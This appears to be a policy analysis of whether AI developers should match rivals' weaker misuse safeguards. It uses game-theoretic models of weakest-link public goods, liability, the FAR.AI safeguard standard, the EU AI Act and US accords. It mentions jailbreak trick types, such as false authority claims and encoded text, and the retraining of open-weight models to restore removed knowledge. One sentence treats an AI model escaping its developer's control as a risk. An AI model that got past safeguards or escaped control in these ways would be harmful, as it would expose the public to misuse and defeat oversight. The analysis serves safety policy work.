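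A developer that underestimates a rival's safeguards can raise the risk of misuse by relaxing its own. Suppose A's developer believes B leaves 4 points, but B's safeguards actually deny 75 percent and leave 2. The attacker's best option is then C, with 3 points. If A's developer relaxes to 60 percent, A leaves 4 points and the risk rises by a third. If the developer instead overestimates B's safeguards, it keeps its own stricter than it needs to and loses some money. A company under commercial pressure is more likely to make the first mistake, because it has a reason to think its own safeguards are strong and its rivals' are weak.

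OpenAI has acknowledged that it makes consequential safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. It was referring more to the training of very advanced models than to filters for customers, but a company without that knowledge would have trouble meeting its own requirement to "rigorously confirm" a rival's failure.

### How one lapse spreads

Williams and colleagues also argue that these clauses could erode standards even if every company measured its rivals perfectly. If developers may match the weakest safeguards among them, the least responsible developer sets the level for all, and one developer lowering its safeguards could lead the others to do the same in quick succession.

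Suppose four developers sell closed models with 10 points of uplift, and each developer's safeguards deny 90 percent of it, so the risk is 1. A fifth developer releases an equally capable closed model whose safeguards deny only 50 percent, and the risk rises to 5. Each of the other four can now drop to 50 percent without increasing the risk from an informed attacker, who can already get 5 points from the fifth model. Two months later, the fifth developer raises its level to 90 percent. The risk returns to 1 if the other four kept their safeguards, but if they all dropped to 50 percent, it stays at 5 until all four return to 90 percent.

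Each of those four decisions was harmless by the marginal test when it was made, but together they turned a two-month lapse into a lasting one. OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than the rival would hardly help, because 51 percent would satisfy it and the risk would settle at 4.9. A better condition would allow matching only if the rival's weakness is permanent. A developer could then match an open-weight model of equal capability, but not a closed model whose developer can repair its filter.

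Standards could also erode gradually, in what Williams and colleagues call the "boiling frog" dynamic. Suppose every developer accepts a new model if it gives attackers at most 10 percent more help than the riskiest model already available. If the highest net uplift starts at 4 points and each release adds the full 10 percent, it reaches 4.4 after one release, 4.8 after two and about 10.4 after ten, more than double the starting level. A fixed limit of 5 points, measured against a world without AI, would have stopped the third release. The earlier objection that gpt-oss's baseline is a moving target is an example of this problem.

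The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has warned that companies' use of marginal risk could lead to such "risk creep". The review of pre-AI and post-AI baselines recommends that developers state which baseline they use and prepare to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. The second recommendation requires someone to track the total risk, and no single developer has a commercial reason to do so.

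The argument for matching fails for some other dangers, because a developer that lowers its safeguards adds to the risk even if its rival's are already low. If each of two models has a 1 percent chance of escaping its developer's control, the chance that at least one does is almost 2 percent. Harm from bad medical advice likewise grows with the number of people who receive it. These risks follow something close to the summation rule, so a clause that covers every kind of danger is harder to defend than one limited to misuse.

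### Liability

A developer that lowers its safeguards to match a rival's may still have to pay for harm its model helps cause. Courts often ask whether the harm would have occurred without the defendant's conduct (the "but for" test), and the developer could answer that the attacker would have used the rival's model instead. Williams and colleagues compare this to the case of a man who became ill after working in five asbestos mines, when exposure at any two would have been enough. Each mine owner could argue that its own precautions would have changed nothing, but courts in some places would hold every owner liable.

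The comparison is imperfect because each mine exposed the worker, whereas a rival's model that the attacker never used contributed nothing to the attack. That seems to weaken the developer's excuse, since its own model gave the help that the rival's only could have given. It would also be difficult to prove that the help mattered.

Installing a safeguard and then removing it could worsen a developer's legal position, because the developer could hardly claim that the danger was unforeseeable after writing a policy to prevent it. OpenAI has promised to announce any relaxation and publish its reasons, which would give the public a chance to object but would also give a victim's lawyers evidence. Williams and colleagues do not provide a full legal analysis, so the size of this risk is uncertain. If companies take it seriously, they may keep safeguards that they could drop under the marginal argument.

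### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, treats safety and security separately. Commitment 5 covers safety mitigations, including measures against misuse, and Commitment 6 covers security against model theft. Williams and colleagues read Commitment 6 as permitting a developer to assess security risk relative to open models. They find it less clear whether a developer may do the same for safety.

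The rule on security fits the net-uplift calculation. Stealing A's parameters adds no uplift if anyone can download a model that offers as much. If the best open-weight model is C, the theft adds 7 points, and the developer should keep its security strong. The comparison also holds over time, because a published model stays available.

The same reasoning could apply to misuse safeguards if an open-weight model gave attackers as much help as the guarded one. It would not justify relaxing a filter just because a closed competitor's filter is currently weak. The Code does not make clear whether a developer may lower its safeguards in Europe to match a closed rival, whatever powers regulators have to enforce the rules.

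## Whether the lowest level of protection can be raised

Developers who match the weakest safeguards among them bring protection down. They could also match each other's improvements, and the theory of weakest-link goods gives some reason to expect this, because when the lowest contribution sets the level for everyone, nobody gains by contributing less than the others.

### Why free riding doesn't pay under the weakest-link rule

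Brooks reproduces a two-player game from a textbook by Jack and David Hirshleifer. Each player decides whether to pay 1 towards a public good, and each gets a benefit of 2 if both pay and nothing otherwise. The players could be two developers of equally capable models, each deciding whether to install a filter, when an attacker will use whichever model lacks one.

The table compares this game with a summation version, in which every filter gives each developer a benefit of 0.75 (an invented number) whatever the other does. Each figure is one developer's benefit minus its cost.

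| This developer | Weakest-link, rival installs | Weakest-link, rival doesn't | Summation, rival installs | Summation, rival doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installs a filter | 1 | −1 | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| Doesn't install one | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

Under summation, a developer does better without a filter whatever its rival does, so both go without and get 0, though each would get 0.5 if both installed one. Under the weakest-link rule, a developer whose rival has installed a filter gets 1 if it does the same and 0 if it doesn't, because its own unguarded model removes the benefit of the rival's filter.

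Both developers want the filters, but they can still end up with none, because one that installs a filter alone loses 1. If a developer believes that its rival will install a filter with probability q, installing its own is worth 2q − 1 on average, so it should install one if q is above one half.

Developers can gain that confidence by acting in turn. If the first installs a filter and the second can see it, the second gets 1 by installing one too and 0 by not, so it installs one. The first can foresee this, so it has reason to install its own. Varian shows that a weakest-link game played in turn has only one equilibrium, the best of the equilibria possible when everyone chooses at once. Harrison and Hirshleifer tested both versions in experiments. The results strongly confirmed the theory when subjects moved in turn, but subjects who submitted sealed choices at the same time made only partial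 progress towards the best outcome.

### Why larger groups fail

*Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) reports the best-known test of simultaneous choice. Students in groups of 14 to 16 each chose a whole number from 1 to 7, which stood for effort, without communicating. In each round a student received 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest number chosen in the group, minus 10 cents times the student's own number. The table gives some of the payoffs.

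| Student's own number | Lowest in the group is 7 | Lowest in the group is 4 | Lowest in the group is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | $1.30 | $0.70 | $0.10 |
| 4 | not possible | $1.00 | $0.40 |
| 1 | not possible | not possible | $0.70 |

Everyone earns the most if all choose 7, and no student can then gain by choosing less. But the students' first choices varied widely, and the experimenters announced the lowest choice in the group after each round. According to Crawford's *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results* (1991), 72 percent of the students had moved to the lowest number allowed by the tenth round, and it was the most common choice in every group.

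The students understood the game. When effort cost nothing, 84 percent chose 7 immediately and 96 percent did so by the fifth round. When effort cost 10 cents again, 84 percent fell to 1 within five rounds. Some of the same students then played in pairs with the original payoffs. Among those who kept the same partner, 90 percent reached 7 within seven rounds, while the choices of those who changed partners every round showed no clear trend.

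Group size matters because a student in a larger group needs more confidence in each of the others before choosing 7. Suppose he thinks that each of them will choose either 7 or 1. Choosing 7 pays more on average than choosing 1 only if the chance that all the others choose 7 is above one half. With one partner, he needs to be 50 percent confident in that partner, and with 14 others who choose independently, about 95 percent confident in each. SecureBio's refusal test covered models from ten developers, and in a group of ten the required confidence is about 93 percent.

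Caparrós and Finus (2020), in *The Corona-Pandemic*, review later experiments with the same payoffs, in which the average choice fell below 2 over successive rounds. They argue that this fall is reasonable once players allow for mistakes, because a player who chooses 1 is sure of 70 cents, while one who chooses 7 relies on nobody else making a mistake. A developer that intends to guard its model well may likewise leave a gap by accident, so its rivals can't be certain of its safeguards even if they trust its intentions.

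AI developers have some advantages over these students. They know who the others are, can test each other's refusals, and can change their safeguards at any time. Public rankings help them see who is lagging. But in the student games, announcing everyone's choices instead of only the lowest seems to have made little difference, so a ranking may not be enough unless developers fear for their reputations.

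Developers know little about each other's costs, which lowers protection further. In *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, Barbieri and Malueg (2011) imagine two countries trying to keep advanced weapons from an enemy that will go to the less guarded source and may then strike either country. Each country knows only its own costs, and it holds back because extra effort is wasted if the other has high costs and so guards less.

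In one of their examples, a contributor with cost c would like a protection level of 1 − c, and costs vary between 0 and 1, with low ones more common. In the best equilibrium, each of two contributors supplies only 1 − √c. If their costs are 0.25 and 0.36, they supply 0.5 and 0.4, so protection is 0.4. Both would be willing to supply 0.64, the level the higher-cost contributor prefers.

If the two can first tell each other their exact costs, neither gains by lying if the other is honest, and they reach 0.64. Overstating a cost may leave one with less protection than it wants, and understating it may commit one to paying for more than it wants. But Barbieri and Malueg also find that if the two can signal only whether their situation is favourable, they won't signal honestly. Developers that exchanged real figures on what a filter costs to run, and how many harmless questions it blocks, might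 therefore agree on a higher level than those that only express support for safety.

### When one developer gains little from protection

These failures all involve contributors who want the public good. In Varian's model, the contributors may value it differently, and the one with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost determines how much of it is provided.

To see why, suppose that effort x gives safeguards a chance of 1 − e^(−x) of stopping an attack. A developer gains v if the attack fails and pays c for each unit of effort. It adds effort until another unit is worth no more than it costs, which happens when v × e^(−x) = c. The level of protection it wants is therefore

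1 − c/v

Suppose one keen developer has a benefit of 20 and a reluctant one has a benefit of 2, and each pays 1 per unit of effort. The keen developer wants 95 percent protection and the reluctant one 50 percent. If their models are equally capable, the attacker uses the reluctant developer's model, so protection is 50 percent and the keen developer has no reason to exceed it. Under summation, the keen developer would supply the whole 95 percent and the reluctant one would contribute nothing.

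If the reluctant developer's benefit falls to 1 or less, it wants no protection, so there is none. Such a developer, like the earlier one that would bear only 2 percent of the harm, wouldn't pay for a filter even if every rival firmly promised to install one.

A developer may have a low ratio because it doubts that anyone will use its model in an attack, or because no court could make it pay for the harm. Its costs may also be high, especially if it publishes open-weight models, because the only effective safeguard may be to withhold a capable model. Doing so could remove the main reason people choose its models.

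Competition can also undo the hopeful result among developers that value protection. In the first game, a developer without a filter might take customers worth g from a rival that has one. If g is 0.5, the developer still prefers to install a filter when its rival does, because 1 is more than 0.5. If g is 1.5, it does better without one. The rival reasons the same way, so both end up with 0 instead of 1. They need a rule that changes the payoffs, because being more confident that the other will install a filter only gives each developer more reason to go without.

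The size of g probably depends on the kind of safeguard. A filter that stops only weapons questions should drive away few customers, but one that blocks advanced hacking may also block work that security companies pay for. Voluntary matching is therefore more promising for biology than for hacking.

Free riding also returns if protection follows a weaker-link rule, which may happen if some attackers don't switch models. In *Transnational public goods*, Arce and Sandler (2001) analyze a game in which two countries each supply 0, 1 or 2 units at a cost of 2 per unit. The table gives one country's benefit minus its cost.

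| This country supplies | Other supplies 0 | Other supplies 1 | Other supplies 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 4.5 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 2.5 | 4 |

If both countries supply 2 units, each gets a payoff of 4. But either could then cut back to 1 unit and get 4.5, so the agreement doesn't hold. If each country makes a definite choice, the only stable outcomes are those in which one supplies 1 unit and gets 1, while the other supplies nothing and gets 3. In another version, where the first unit from a country acting alone brings less benefit, it is stable for both to supply 2 units, but so are several worse outcomes.

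This complicates the earlier argument for careful developers, because the more their safeguards protect the public regardless of what rivals do, the more those rivals can rely on them.

### Paying for the reluctant developer's share

Under the weakest-link rule, contributors who want more protection can get it by paying the one who wants least. In the example with benefits of 20 and 2, the combined benefit is greatest when each developer supplies about 91 percent protection. Compared with the 50 percent outcome, the developer with the benefit of 20 then gains about 6.5, net of its own extra effort, while the other loses about 0.9. A payment from the first to the second of between about 0.9 and 6.5 therefore leaves both better off.

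Caparrós and Finus (2020), in *Public good agreements under the weakest‐link technology*, prove a more general version for agreements between countries. An agreement has no effect unless it includes the country that wants the least protection, because that country otherwise holds everyone to its own level. But without payments, that country is worse off inside the agreement and leaves. With suitable payments, a pair of countries that includes it always gains enough for both to stay.

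Their survey of the theory adds that an agreement covering everyone can hold if one member wants much more protection than the rest, because that member can afford to pay the others and one departure may leave them all with no agreement. This happens mostly when the total gain from cooperating is small. They applied the result to Covid, where a few rich countries had reason to pay for control measures in many poorer ones.

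Paying AI developers to improve weak safeguards is harder. Paying one company gives others a reason to weaken their safeguards, or to threaten to, and the payer would also have to check the result. No current measure pays a lax developer directly.

Supplying a safeguard directly may work better than paying for it. Caparrós and Finus cite theoretical work by Vicary and Sandler in which in-kind help raises the equilibrium level of protection, and they point to the masks and ventilators that countries sent each other in 2020. If free software and advice cut the reluctant developer's cost per unit of effort from 1 to 0.2, the level it chooses for itself rises from 50 to 90 percent. The student groups responded in the same way when effort became free. Cheaper safeguards also need no enforcement, but they don't help with a developer that places no value on protection and still faces some cost.

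Members of the Frontier Model Forum have committed to developing and sharing methods of preventing misuse. The Forum's brief on biological misuse suggests that developers share information on AI-enabled threats with companies that make DNA. The commitments apply to the Forum's members, all of which have published safety frameworks, so the least-guarded developers benefit only if they choose to use what the members release.

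Much of the shared material wouldn't help open-weight developers, who need safeguards that remain in the model after publication, such as removing dangerous biology from the training data or removing that knowledge from the finished model. According to the Forum, users may be able to restore knowledge removed from a finished model with modest effort, for example by retraining it on a small set of examples. Removing the training data may also eliminate knowledge that vaccine researchers need, and a model may still infer some of what is missing.

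### Leading and excluding

A developer can lead by installing strong safeguards first and letting others see them. In Varian's model, this is enough to reach the best equilibrium, but that is only the level the most reluctant developer wants. Leadership would bring the keen developer and the reluctant one to 50 percent, and raising protection further would require payments or rules.

Developers that adopt safeguards first can also make it easier for others to follow. Once several developers run a filter on a commercial model without losing many customers, others know that it is possible. Anthropic has promised to match significantly better safeguards where it can do so at similar cost. With such promises, one developer's improvement can raise the standard for others, but only for those that have made them.

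Arce and Sandler treat leadership as a way to coordinate countries by signaling to each one what to do. For weaker-link goods, they find arrangements that every country gains by following and that produce better results than the countries would reach separately. Their calculations assume identical countries, which limits how far the results apply to a group that includes both OpenAI and a small open-weight company.

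Caparrós and Finus report that players in laboratory games reached the best outcome when they could exclude others from the group that shared the good. Exclusion works there because an excluded player's low contribution no longer affects the rest. A lax AI developer, however, still endangers everyone after its rivals stop dealing with it. Cloud companies could inconvenience amateurs by refusing to host a poorly guarded open-weight model, but a capable group could run its own copy.

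In the team-formation experiment that Caparrós and Finus describe, players could announce that they wanted to join a team, which formed only if everyone who had announced confirmed. Each member then proposed a number, and the lowest proposal automatically applied to all members. Members confirmed in about 90 percent of cases, and the lowest numbers were typically between 4 and 7 instead of close to 1.

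Developers could make a similar conditional promise, each committing to a stated safeguard on the day all the others do, so that none would risk paying for it alone. In the experiment, however, players who stayed outside such a promise could still choose a low number and reduce everyone's payoff. In Caparrós and Finus's terms, the group would have to include the developer that wants the least protection.

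### Liability and a minimum standard

Courts could change the payoffs by making developers pay for harm, but Varian finds that the form of liability matters. Under strict liability, a party pays for the damage however careful it was. If the keen developer had to compensate the reluctant one for every successful attack, the reluctant one would lose nothing in an attack and would stop guarding its model. This may do no harm under summation, because the developer with the lowest costs should be doing all the work anyway, but it removes the protection under the weakest-link rule.

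A negligence rule avoids this. The court sets a level of care, and a developer that falls below it pays the others' losses if an attack succeeds. With benefits of 20 and 2, the court would set the level at 91 percent. If the keen developer complies, the reluctant one would lose 22 in an attack instead of 2 if it guarded less, so it also does best to comply. A developer that meets the standard owes nothing, so neither has a reason to exceed it. Developers can also infer from the standard which level the others are likely to choose.

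The public would be the main victim of a mass-casualty attack, so in practice the damages would be far larger than another developer's losses. The rule would still fail if the court couldn't reach the company's assets or investigators couldn't identify the model the attacker had used.

A court or regulator would need a definition of adequate care. Timm and colleagues propose one in the FAR.AI Minimal Standard for Safeguards, Version 1.0. It requires developers to use reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards, so that users cannot reliably get practical help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks through any known or easily discovered version of certain common tricks. The tricks come from a list of 67 techniques, such as false claims of authority and encoded text, which testers can combine in more than 100 million ways.

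The standard is deliberately modest. It covers attacks that cheap automated testing can find, and developers can meet it with publicly described defences that some already use. Its authors say a model that passes may still be insecure, but one that fails has safeguards behind the state of the art. They plan to make it stricter as attacks and defences improve.

Version 1.0 leaves out attacks that adapt to a model's replies. FAR.AI also counts a trick as universal only if it succeeds more than 75 percent of the time in at least one field, so a developer could avoid any universal failure while several tricks still worked on half the dangerous questions. If those tricks worked on different questions, a patient attacker could combine them.

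Another difficulty is that the standard sets the same test for every model, whatever its capability. In the three-model example, a rule that no model may leave an attacker more than 1 point of help would require denying attackers 90 percent of A's uplift, 87.5 percent of B's and about 67 percent of C's. Such a rule would demand the most from the strongest models, but regulators would have to measure uplift, which is much harder than trying a list of tricks on a model. C's developer couldn't meet either the standard or this rule after publication.

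FAR.AI can't compel anyone to follow its standard. Its first ranking covered four flagship models from American companies, and Google's and xAI's did worst. The standard can therefore put pressure on the companies with the least-guarded of those four models, but the ranking did not include open-weight models from Z.ai or Moonshot, which are less capable but easier to strip of their safeguards.

### Whom the laws and accords bind

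Governments can bind developers that don't want to join a voluntary effort. The EU's AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk" must assess and reduce that risk, even if they release the weights openly. The Act presumes a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the European Commission can also designate models below that threshold as posing it.

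Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by fining a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order the developer to withdraw a model from the market. On paper, the Act covers a sufficiently large Chinese open-weight model offered in Europe, as well as the models of the French company Mistral. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

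In practice the Act constrains companies with European customers or offices much more than a company that only uploads files. A withdrawal order can stop a developer and its distributors from offering a model, but it can't remove the copies people have made. The Act also sets no fixed level of protection, and instead requires a developer to convince the Commission that its measures are adequate.

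American state laws cover fewer developers and require less of them. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, a similar law, takes effect in January 2027.

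These laws require a company to keep its own promises, so they make it harder to drop a safeguard quietly. They don't stop a company from promising little, or from writing a framework that lets it match a weaker rival. A small company can publish a capable open-weight model without reaching the revenue threshold. Chinese developers may fall below one or both thresholds, and California would struggle to collect a penalty from a company with no business there.

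Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord of 29 September 2026. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police", with internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. It has no legal force. The two companies that did worst in FAR.AI's tests signed it, so an auditor who examined misuse filters could improve the weakest of the leading closed models. The accord doesn't cover Z.ai, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba or Mistral.

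The US-China dialogue is the only one of these measures that involves China's government, which has direct authority over most of the leading open-weight developers. Axios reported that the United States announced in late September a channel for reporting AI incidents and a continuing series of talks, with the next exchange due by November. Neither the channel nor the talks set a level of safeguards or bind any developer.

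Going by Caparrós and Finus's theory, an agreement would have to include China, because American companies can't raise the lowest level of protection by improving only their own models. It would also have to leave Chinese developers no worse off, for example by offering them shared testing tools or better access to computing power in return for withholding a dangerous model. Offering computing power would be politically difficult, because the United States restricts China's access to advanced chips for other reasons.

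An agreement between the US and China would be easier to check for closed models, whose safeguards outsiders can test repeatedly and developers can repair. For open-weight models, it would have to apply before release, when only the developer has the model. The two governments would need to agree on a test of how much the model helps an attacker once its safeguards are removed, and on who may run the test. The agreement would not cover Mistral, but the EU's AI Act already gives the European Commission authority over the company.
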